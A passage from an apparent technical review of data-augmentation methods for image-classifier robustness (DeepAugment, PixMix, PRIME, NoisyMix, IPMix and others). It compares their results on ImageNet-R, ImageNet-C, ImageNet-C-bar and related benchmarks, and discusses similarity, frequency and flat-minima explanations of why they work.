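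To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for object names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid annotators selected the images that showed the right object, and graduate students then checked the labels. The dataset also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, excluding its mirrored duplicates and plain black images.

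The test covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because some classes, such as triceratops, already had many renditions in ImageNet, and renditions of others, such as radiator, were hard to find. The researchers also wanted mistakes to be clear-cut. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

| Training | ImageNet-R error |
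|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 58.9% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58.7% |
| Style transfer | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% |

ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many labelled images as the usual training set, but pretraining on it reduced the error by only 1.1 points. AugMix reduced it by 5.0 points, DeepAugment by 6.1, and the two together by 10.7, so their effects are almost additive. The best ResNet-50 still misclassifies more than half of the renditions.

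Gavrikov and Keuper's error rates for the standard, AugMix, DeepAugment and combined models are all within 0.1 points of the original ones, which suggests that they tested the same trained networks. If so, their results confirm the original measurements but do not show that retraining would give the same gains.

The kind of extra data matters a great deal. Pretraining on Instagram photographs reduced ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, compared with 47.9% for the same network with DeepAugment and AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so the test images may resemble this model's training images. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) reports an even better result, 88.9% accuracy, for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.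 Those images probably include many renditions too. DeepAugment's results are therefore most informative about networks trained only on photographs.

### Real blur, storefronts and fashion photographs

The other three test sets in the DeepAugment paper contain changes that occur in real photographs.

*Real Blurry Images* consists of 1,000 Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, found by searching for class names together with the word "blurry". It tests whether better results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur carry over to blur from real cameras.

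*StreetView StoreFronts* contains Google Street View pictures of shops and other businesses in 20 categories, such as bakery, pharmacy and gym. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set differs from the training data in only the country (France), the year (2017 or 2018) or the camera.

*DeepFashion Remixed* has 48,000 training images and 13 types of clothing, and one image can show several types. Its eight test sets change the size of the garment in the image, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Its metric is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a model ranks images that contain a type of garment above those that do not.

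| Test | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Blurry Images, error | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Storefronts in France, error | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |
| Storefronts, old camera, error | 28.6% | 28.0% | 31.2% | – |
| DeepFashion Remixed, mAP (higher is better) | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 | – |

Methods that did well on synthetic blur also tended to do well on real blur, which supports using synthetic corruptions as a test. But training with both AugMix and DeepAugment reduced error by only 7 points on real blur, compared with 20 points on ImageNet-C's four blurs, where average error fell from 65% to 45%. The real-blur test has only 1,000 images, so the 0.2-point difference between AugMix and DeepAugment means little.

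On storefronts, DeepAugment raised the error in every test, including the one on ordinary images. The change of country roughly doubled the error for every method. AugMix did slightly better than standard training, but its 1.3-point gain in France is small compared with the 28-point gap between France and the old-camera test. These results are also hard to check, because Google's rules allowed each version of the dataset to be kept for only 30 days, and co-author Basart (2021) reported in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, that the team could not release it.

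DeepAugment scored 1.2 points higher than standard training on altered fashion photographs, but its score on ordinary ones rose by at least as much. It raised the score from 50.5 to 54.6 for clothes that nobody was wearing, but lowered it slightly, from 39.4 to 38.3, when garments took up little of the image. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method improved results on altered photographs much more than its gains on ordinary ones would explain.

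Both augmentations also helped little on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Using both raised accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, whereas pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised it to 11.4%.

### How well texture bias explains the results

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this pattern to texture bias, the tendency of standard networks to classify objects by texture, so that a cat covered in elephant skin is labeled an elephant. A network that recognizes animals by their fur has trouble with a cartoon or a plastic toy. DeepAugment makes surface detail unreliable during training, so the network has to learn other cues, such as outlines, that remain in renditions. The same explanation could also apply to noise and blur, because both damage fine detail.

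DeepAugment does not simulate a change of country. French storefronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and distorting the surface of a Canadian pharmacy does not make it look French. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation may mainly reduce texture bias, or that current augmentations are not varied enough to imitate such differences. Changes in viewpoint pose a similar problem, because new colors and textures cannot show the back of a jacket photographed from the front.

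Later measurements support part of this account. When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with conflicting shapes and textures, the standard ResNet-50 chose the shape over the texture 21% of the time. The rate was 30% with AugMix, 39% with DeepAugment and 52% with both. The four models rank in the same order on ImageNet-R.

Across a wider range of models, however, reliance on shape predicts robustness poorly. The network trained only on stylized images relied on shape more than any of these four, but it misclassified 59.8% of ImageNet-R, slightly more than the AugMix model. Gavrikov and Keuper found no consistent relationship between shape bias and performance on corrupted images. The augmented models also still used fine detail. When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure of images, leaving only fine detail, the model trained with both methods kept 9% of its normal accuracy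 on average, compared with 1% for the standard model.

The premise itself is also disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflicting images favored texture by spreading it over the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% in the shuffled condition. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They used mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the exact percentages may not hold for harder images.

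They did not test DeepAugment. If they are right, though, it may work by helping the network recognize local shapes more reliably, rather than by reducing its reliance on texture. DeepAugment would still improve performance on renditions, but the weakness it corrects would not be texture bias.

### Changes of shape, pose and region

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, separated changes of appearance from changes of geometry more directly. They collected images of ten kinds of object, including cars, chairs and boats, that differ from the training images in one respect at a time. A car might have an unusual shape, or appear from an unusual angle or in bad weather. They tested style transfer, AugMix and PixMix (which mixes training images with fractals and similar pictures), but not DeepAugment. The table gives the classification accuracy of a ResNet-50.

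| Training | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.7% | 76.1% | 67.6% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| Style transfer | 65.6% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| AugMix | 68.9% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| PixMix | 69.0% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Zhao and colleagues' results support the conclusion that these augmentations help much less with geometry than with appearance and occasionally do harm. This is weaker than the paper's own claim, which is that augmentation helps mostly with appearance and slightly reduced performance on new shapes and poses in all the experiments. Style transfer lowered accuracy on new shapes by 3.1 points, but AugMix and PixMix changed the shape and pose results by no more than 0.3 points, about the variation between training runs. In object detection, where the model must also locate the object, style transfer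 and PixMix improved results by 1.2 to 2.5 points for shape and pose and by 5.1 to 6.4 points for bad weather.

NeMo, a different kind of network that represents objects in three dimensions, helped more with new shapes and poses. It estimated orientation correctly for 51.7% of objects with new shapes, compared with 43.5% for a ResNet-50, and for 56.9% of objects in new poses, compared with 45.2%. Adding AugMix to NeMo raised its accuracy in bad weather from 49.8% to 56.7% without losing the advantage on shape and pose.

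DeepAugment might also do better on geometry with other image-to-image networks. Basart notes that the team did not try any geometric ones, such as NeRF, which can show a scene from new viewpoints.

Richards and colleagues measured regional differences as the gap in accuracy between images from Europe and images from Africa. They used DollarStreet and GeoDE, two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world.

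| ResNet-50 training | Gap on DollarStreet | Gap on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.2 points | 5.0 points |
| AugMix | 14.2 points | 3.1 points |
| "Deep AugMix" (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 13.5 points | 5.2 points |

AugMix narrowed both gaps a little, while the combination narrowed one and slightly widened the other. Each row describes a single trained network, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

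Training on more representative photographs had a much larger effect. Richards and colleagues took a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on DollarStreet images. The gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on other DollarStreet images, and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, a dataset they had not used in the retraining.

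## PixMix: mixing fractals and feature visualizations into training images

PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and with abstract pictures derived from neural networks, and keeps the photographs' labels. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to improve robustness, calibration and anomaly detection together. It greatly reduced errors on images with noise or overlaid patterns but helped less with blur. Most of its gain on corrupted CIFAR images came from the repeated mixing rather than the fractals. Later methods have surpassed its scores.

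### The aim of improving every safety measure

The PixMix paper treats five properties as safety measures: accuracy on corrupted images, stable predictions under small changes, resistance to adversarial attacks, calibration and anomaly detection. An adversarial attack is a tiny change to an image, computed to cause a mistake.

Earlier methods often improved some of these properties and worsened others. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, is an extreme case. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that one version of it lowered the mean flip rate from 58.0% to 38.5% but raised mCE from 78.2% to 92.6%. They also cite work by Chun and colleagues in which augmentations helped with corrupted images but weakened anomaly detection. One plausible reason is that a network trained to ignore changes may also ignore signs that an image is unfamiliar.

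The question was whether one method could be a Pareto improvement over standard training, meaning better on at least one measure and worse on none. A method that cuts corruption error by ten points but raises calibration error by one point does not qualify, even if most users would prefer it.

### Entropy and structural complexity

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that earlier augmentations altered images, for example by shifting them, or made them more random, for example by adding noise, but rarely added new structure. Random noise has maximal entropy because each pixel is unpredictable, so fully describing the image requires listing every pixel. But noise has almost no structure, since one patch of it looks much like another.

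Structural complexity is the degree of organization. Fractals have a lot of it because a short rule produces shapes that repeat at many scales. It is commonly measured by fractal dimension. The Koch curve, a snowflake-like outline, consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the full size, so its dimension is ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26, compared with 1 for an ordinary line.

The PixMix mixing set contains two kinds of picture:

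- 14,230 color fractals from curated collections on DeviantArt, an art-sharing website
- 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate a particular neuron as strongly as possible

The feature visualizations come from the early layers of several convolutional networks and show stripes, curves and other repeating patterns. Neither the visualizations nor the fractals belong to any class, so a photograph of a bird mixed with a fractal keeps the label "bird".

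### How PixMix alters an image

PixMix alters each photograph in three steps:

1. With a probability of 50%, it applies one random operation, such as a rotation or posterizing.
2. It draws a number of mixing rounds between 0 and $k$. The default is $k = 4$, which gives two rounds on average.
3. In each round, it takes either a newly altered copy of the original photograph or a picture from the mixing set, with equal probability. It then blends this into the current image by addition or multiplication.

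With these settings, about 39% of the training images receive no fractal or feature visualization at all, and 10% stay as they were.

The exact formulas are in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, which adapts the original code for a library of anomaly-detection tools. Let $x$ be the brightness of a pixel in the current image and $z$ the brightness of the same pixel in the added picture, both between 0 and 1. With weights $a$ and $b$, the new value is

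$$x_{\text{add}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + a(2x - 1) + b(2z - 1)\bigr] \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{\text{mult}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x)^a (2z)^b$$

Suppose $x = 0.7$, $z = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$. Addition gives ½ × [1 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.6)] = 0.57. Multiplication gives ½ × 1.4^0.8 × 0.4^0.3, or about 0.50. The dark fractal pixel darkens the photograph in both cases. A medium-gray pixel ($z = 0.5$) would have no effect in either formula.

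The weights in this example add up to 1.1. In AugMix they always add up to 1, but PixMix draws $a$ and $b$ independently. Half the time both are positive, and the other half $a$ is above 1 and $b$ is negative. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the added pictures show. At the CIFAR setting of $\beta = 3$, the weights average 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case and 1.25 and −0.25 in the second. A negative weight inverts the added picture. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = -0.3$, addition turns the same pixel into 0.83, so the dark part of the fractal now brightens the photograph. The code clips values to the range from 0 to 1.

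The exact settings matter little. When Hendrycks and colleagues varied $k$ from 2 to 4 and $\beta$ from 3 to 5, the error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 30.5% and 31.6%.

### Robustness on CIFAR and ImageNet

For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet for 100 epochs. For ImageNet, they continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. They ran AugMix without its consistency loss.

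| Test | Standard | AugMix, no consistency loss | Stylized ImageNet | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 26.4% | 12.4% | – | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error | 50.0% | 35.4% | – | 30.5% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 78.2% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-C-bar, error | 61.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.8% | 61.7% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet-P, mean flip rate | 58.0% | 52.7% | 54.4% | 51.1% |

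PixMix did best on every test except ImageNet-R, where Stylized ImageNet had the advantage of training on painted images. PixMix also had slightly lower clean error than standard training on all three datasets.

The gains on ImageNet-C varied widely. This table averages the published corruption errors within each group.

| Corruptions | Standard | AugMix, no consistency loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
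| Noise | 79.3% | 69.7% | 52.0% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Weather | 72.3% | 65.8% | 60.0% |
| Digital | 79.3% | 72.3% | 69.3% |

More than half of PixMix's overall gain came from contrast and the three kinds of noise. It did worse than AugMix on blur and barely changed the result for frosted-glass blur (90% to 88%).

The gain on contrast, from 75% to 53%, may partly reflect overlap between the training augmentations and the test corruptions. According to a comment in the pytorch-ood code, the original PixMix operations, unlike AugMix's, included contrast and brightness, although the PixMix paper describes its augmentations as non-overlapping. However, the average over the other 13 corruptions also falls by about 12 points, so the overlap explains little of the overall result.

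On ImageNet-C-bar, PixMix reduced the error by 16.7 points, compared with 6.0 for Mixup, the next-best method in the main comparison. Three corruptions account for 60% of PixMix's gain: concentric waves (error fell from 86% to 48%), single-frequency waves (80% to 47%) and cloud-like plasma noise (77% to 48%). All three lay a pattern over the photograph, much as PixMix does in training, and Mintun and colleagues did not choose the corruptions to be unlike fractals. The test may therefore be easier for PixMix than for other methods.

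The main comparison leaves out DeepAugment, but a supplementary one includes two related methods, EDSR and Noise2Net. Training on EDSR's distorted images alone gave an mCE of 65.4%, about the same as PixMix, and Noise2Net's error on ImageNet-R was 2.5 points lower than PixMix's. In the DeepAugment paper, adding the second network to EDSR lowered mCE by 3.6 points, so the full DeepAugment method is probably stronger than PixMix on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, PixMix was 10 points better than EDSR.

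PixMix slightly improved robustness to adversarial attacks but still offered almost no protection. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, a quarter of the limit in one of the paper's adversarial training runs. PixMix reduced the error under attack from 91.3% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the accuracy of every method in the main comparison fell to zero.

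### How the missing consistency loss affects the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss because it needs at least three times as much memory per batch. PixMix also trains without such a loss, so leaving it out makes the comparison between the augmentations fairer, but it understates the performance of AugMix as originally published.

PixMix leads AugMix by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. Adding AugMix's consistency loss would cut each lead to about one point if it helped as much as it did in the AugMix paper (1.9 and 3.9 points). On ImageNet, AugMix with this loss lowered mCE by 12.2 points from its own baseline, compared with 12.4 for PixMix.

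The complete AugMix, which includes a consistency loss, had a mean flip rate of 37.4% on ImageNet-P, far below PixMix's 51.1%. The loss probably moves AugMix ahead of PixMix on prediction stability.

Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) retrained both methods in *IPMix* and obtained similar results for PixMix, with 31.1% error on CIFAR-100-C and an mCE of 65.4%. AugMix scored 33.3% and 68.5%, so PixMix still led, but by a smaller margin. However, their AugMix model had a flip rate of 52.3%, which suggests that they also trained it without the consistency loss.

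### Whether PixMix was the first to improve every measure

In the PixMix paper's ImageNet results, AutoAugment, AugMix and Noise2Net each beat standard training on all 12 reported figures, which cover clean accuracy, robustness, stability, calibration and anomaly detection. These results contradict the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that PixMix is the first augmentation method to achieve a Pareto improvement over standard training on a broad range of safety measures.

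PixMix improved safety measures more consistently across datasets than AugMix or AutoAugment. It improved all five measures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and all four that the paper reports for ImageNet. AugMix did the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its anomaly detection on CIFAR-10 was worse than the standard model's. AutoAugment made both CIFAR models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. PixMix's gains were also usually larger. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the size and consistency of PixMix's improvements better than a claim that it was the first method to improve all the measures.

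### What the pictures and the mixing contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 whether fractals and feature visualizations matter by replacing them with other pictures. They also tried mixing each photograph only with altered copies of itself.

| Pictures mixed in | CIFAR-100-C error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no mixing | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Altered copies of the photograph only | 34.1% | 96.7% |
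| StyleGAN (images from a generator network) | 37.3% | 97.0% |
| Dead leaves (overlapping random squares) | 36.2% | 94.1% |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 36.1% | 94.4% |
| 300,000 random photographs | 34.5% | 94.7% |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals) | 33.9% | 98.2% |
| Color fractals | 32.3% | 95.5% |
| Feature visualizations | 30.3% | 91.5% |
| Color fractals and feature visualizations | 30.5% | 92.9% |

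Mixing without any added images accounts for 15.9 of the 19.5 points that PixMix gained on CIFAR-100-C. Four of the alternative image sets did worse than using no added images. The improvement under adversarial attack, however, depends entirely on the added images.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that structural complexity is important, which fits the advantage of color fractals over random squares and noise. But Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own mixing method and found almost no difference. Errors on CIFAR-100-C ranged only from 28.4% to 29.2% across six picture sets, including dead leaves, noise and the original PixMix pictures. The source of the pictures may matter less when the mixing is more varied.

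Feature visualizations come from trained networks, so they might transfer what those networks have learned to the classifier, a process known as knowledge distillation. To test this on ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues used only visualizations from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which matched the classifier's architecture and dataset. The mCE was 64.3%, slightly better than the 65.8% with the full mixing set, so knowledge from other kinds of network is not necessary. Fractals alone gave 68.2%.

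PixMix also tests generating new feature visualizations from the classifier as it trains. This slowed training considerably and gave a slightly higher CIFAR-100-C error (31.4%) but a slightly lower error under attack (90.6%).

### Later and parallel methods

*PRIME*, published in the same month as PixMix, also mixes altered images but takes the opposite view of entropy. Modas and colleagues chose the most random transformations possible within limits on strength and smoothness. There are three kinds: random filters, smooth distortions of an image's geometry and random changes of color. The color transformation, for example, turns a pixel value $x$ into

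$$x + \sum_{n} \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$$

where the $\beta_n$ are random numbers. Because $n$ can be in the hundreds, two similar shades can receive very different new values, which looks like noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with color changes alone raised accuracy on noisy images from 27% to 67%, and all three kinds together raised it to 79%. On the full ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME reached 55.0% accuracy without a consistency loss, compared with 52.6% for DeepAugment and 48.3% for AugMix. Combining PRIME with DeepAugment raised this to 59.9%.

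*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) added random noise and a form of Mixup to AugMix. It blends images either at the input or inside the network, and adds noise to the blend. A consistency loss encourages similar predictions for a blend of two original images and a blend of their AugMix versions. Simply adding Mixup had worsened results in the AugMix paper, but this combination improved them. Accuracy rose from AugMix's 66.7% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100-C, from 41.0% to 45.7% on ImageNet-R, and from 48.3% to 52.3% on ImageNet-C. However, NoisyMix trains on white noise, which is also in the ImageNet-C test. Without the noise corruptions, the gain on ImageNet-C shrinks from 4.0 to 1.9 points.

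IPMix is the most direct successor to PixMix. Huang and colleagues first combined Mixup, CutMix and AugMix, and found that the combination did no better on CIFAR-100-C than standard training. They suspected that too much distortion and the mixing of labels caused this, so IPMix always keeps the original label. It blends fractals into the whole photograph or a patch, which may be a long, thin "scar". Besides addition and multiplication, it can copy randomly chosen pixels from the fractal. It also applies ordinary operations such as solarizing, and averages several chains of changes as AugMix does. IPMix reduced CIFAR-100-C error to 28.6%, from 31.1% with PixMix, and ImageNet mCE to 63.0%, from 65.4%. Removing the ordinary operations increased error the most on both datasets, to 34% on CIFAR-100-C.

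Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report the newest results in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They replaced about half of the training photographs in each epoch with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and applied style transfer to some of the images. Generated images often have realistic shapes but flawed textures, which style transfer replaces. Style transfer made the generated images much worse by a standard measure of image quality, but more useful for training. The method also uses TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image.

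To get their best scores, Siedel and colleagues trained for 600 epochs. On CIFAR, they also erased random parts of images and added types of noise that the test doesn't include. They trained NoisyMix for 600 epochs too. The table gives accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions. TinyImageNet is a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
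| NoisyMix | 92.80% | 72.78% | 41.31% |
| Stylized synthetic images | 93.54% | 74.90% | 50.15% |

(The paper's abstract gives 50.86% for TinyImageNet-C.) The lead on CIFAR-10-C is small. The generated images contributed only part of the gain. In shorter training runs on CIFAR-100, style transfer and TrivialAugment together raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 70.1%, and adding generated images raised it to 71.6%. On the dissimilar corruptions of CIFAR-10-C-bar and CIFAR-100-C-bar, the best models reached 88.4% and 64.3%. With style transfer, each training epoch on CIFAR-100 took 2.7 times as long as with standard training, compared with 2.1 times for NoisyMix.

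## Why the augmentations work and which corruptions they miss

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix all improve accuracy on corruptions that were absent from their training images. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The augmented images may resemble the test corruptions, the augmentations may change which spatial frequencies the classifier relies on, or they may lead training to a smoother solution that tolerates many kinds of change. Similarity has the best experimental support. Frequency explains part of the pattern, especially for noise, and the evidence for smoothness is mixed. The gains shrink on unfamiliar corruptions and disappear on ImageNet-D, which places objects in unusual generated scenes.

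### Similarity between training images and test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 models, each with a single type of image operation, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as translation helped considerably, while color operations did not. The results of the geometric operations resemble motion blur when overlaid, so they looked for a way to measure how closely transforms resemble each other.

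They started with a Wide ResNet trained only with ordinary crops and flips. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat{f}(x)$. They described a transform $t$ by the average change it makes to these numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

Two transforms are similar if their lists are close, even if their algorithms are unrelated. For example, solarizing is close to impulse noise.

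The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) between an augmentation method and a corruption uses only the closest match. If $A$ is a large random sample of the method's transforms and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption, then

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

Suppose each transform had only two features, the average corruption was at (3, 4), and three sampled augmentations were at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−6, 2). Their distances from the average corruption would be 5, 1 and 9.2, and the MSD is the smallest of these, 1. The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption would be 4.6, which wouldn't show that one augmentation was a close match.

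The closest match between an augmentation and a corruption matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

They then trained models with all 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary images. Published methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of an image, was close to the noise corruptions and to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels.

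In a further test, adding a few operations similar to the test corruption lowered error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. This helps explain why variety mattered so much in the AugMix and DeepAugment experiments. A broad method is more likely to produce images that resemble any given corruption, and the images that resemble none do little harm.

### How much the gains shrink on dissimilar corruptions

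If the gains come from similarity, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To build ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, color distortions and noise. They generated many candidate sets that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for a standard model, and kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results.

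The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50, and the last two columns give the improvement over standard training in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
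| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian kept one eighth of its gain on the dissimilar corruptions, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. AugMix kept somewhat more of its gain on CIFAR-10, where it lowered error from 27.0% to 11.1% on the standard corruptions and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the dissimilar ones.

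ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as architecture or more training data, and these did not do consistently worse on it. A small Vision Transformer, for example, did 3.4 points better.

The remaining gains were uneven. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error on single-frequency waves from 79% to 48%, but on inverse sparkles only from 77% to 74%. AugMix alone reduced error on blue noise from 69% to 43% but did not reduce it on plasma noise or sparkles. Blue noise resembles impulse noise, so it may not belong in a set of dissimilar corruptions. Without blue noise and the checkerboard corruption, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were almost no better than standard training, and AugMix's advantage shrank to 3.1 points.

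PixMix's results are compatible with the similarity explanation, even though it gained more on ImageNet-C-bar (16.7 points) than on ImageNet-C (about 10 points of plain error). Most of the larger gain came from corruptions that resemble the patterns PixMix overlays, though nobody appears to have measured the MSD between PixMix and these corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning a method on one set of corruptions and testing it on a dissimilar set. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to the 15 in the main test to serve this purpose well.

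### Sensitivity to different spatial frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time to the test images:

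$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of standard size whose frequency and direction depend on $i$ and $j$, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. Plotting the error rate for each wave gives a heat map, with low frequencies in the center and high frequencies toward the edges.

Corruptions also have a frequency profile, found by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly change high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones.

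On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues compared a network with standard training to one trained adversarially and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. The standard network was sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. When the noise was only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

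Consistent with this, noise training and adversarial training both improved accuracy on noise and many blurs but lowered it on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast change, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Adding noise to training images probably helps because networks otherwise rely on fine detail that people barely notice. An ImageNet classifier trained and tested on only the high frequencies of images reached more than 50% accuracy, although the filtered images looked almost blank. Noise makes this detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on broader patterns, which fog and low contrast disrupt.

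AugMix avoids this trade-off. In Hendrycks and colleagues' sensitivity maps for CIFAR-10, a standard Wide ResNet had an error rate above 80% at high frequencies. The AugMix network was far more robust at middle and high frequencies and stayed robust at low ones. On ImageNet, AugMix also reduced the corruption error on contrast and on fog, where it fell from 75% to 67%. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern for AutoAugment and concluded that a diverse set of augmentations can reduce the trade-off.

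However, frequency alone does not determine whether an augmentation helps. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the drop to the damage such noise does to images' natural statistics.

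AutoAugment's results on fog are also hard to explain by similarity, since MSD did not predict them. PixMix is another problem for the frequency explanation, because it helped greatly with noise and little with blur, though both affect high frequencies. Blur removes fine detail while noise adds misleading detail, and a method can protect against one but not the other.

### Smoothness and flat minima

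A more general explanation concerns the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it a lot. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima and that these make a network more robust to changes of any kind. The argument has three steps:

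1. A small change $\delta$ to an image has the same effect on the output as some small change $\Delta$ to the weights, so that $f(x+\delta;\theta) = f(x;\theta+\Delta)$.
2. Suppose the augmented images fill a ball of radius $\gamma_A$ around each original, and the network has zero loss on all of them. The loss must then also stay at zero in a ball around the network's weights, with radius $\gamma_\Theta = \gamma_A\,\sigma^{x}_{\min}/\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}$. The two $\sigma$ values describe how weakly the output can respond to the image and how strongly it can respond to the weights.
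3. A larger flat region gives a lower upper bound on the error under a new distribution.

With probability at least $1-p$, the bound is

$$\text{error on new data} < \text{loss on augmented data} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Div} + \max_k \sqrt{\frac{v_k \ln(N/v_k) + \ln(M/p)}{N}}$$

Div measures how far the new distribution is from the original one, and $N$ is the number of training samples. $M$ is the number of small regions needed to cover the space of possible weights, and $v_k$ measures the complexity of the networks in region $k$. A larger $\gamma_\Theta$ means fewer regions, which lowers the last term.

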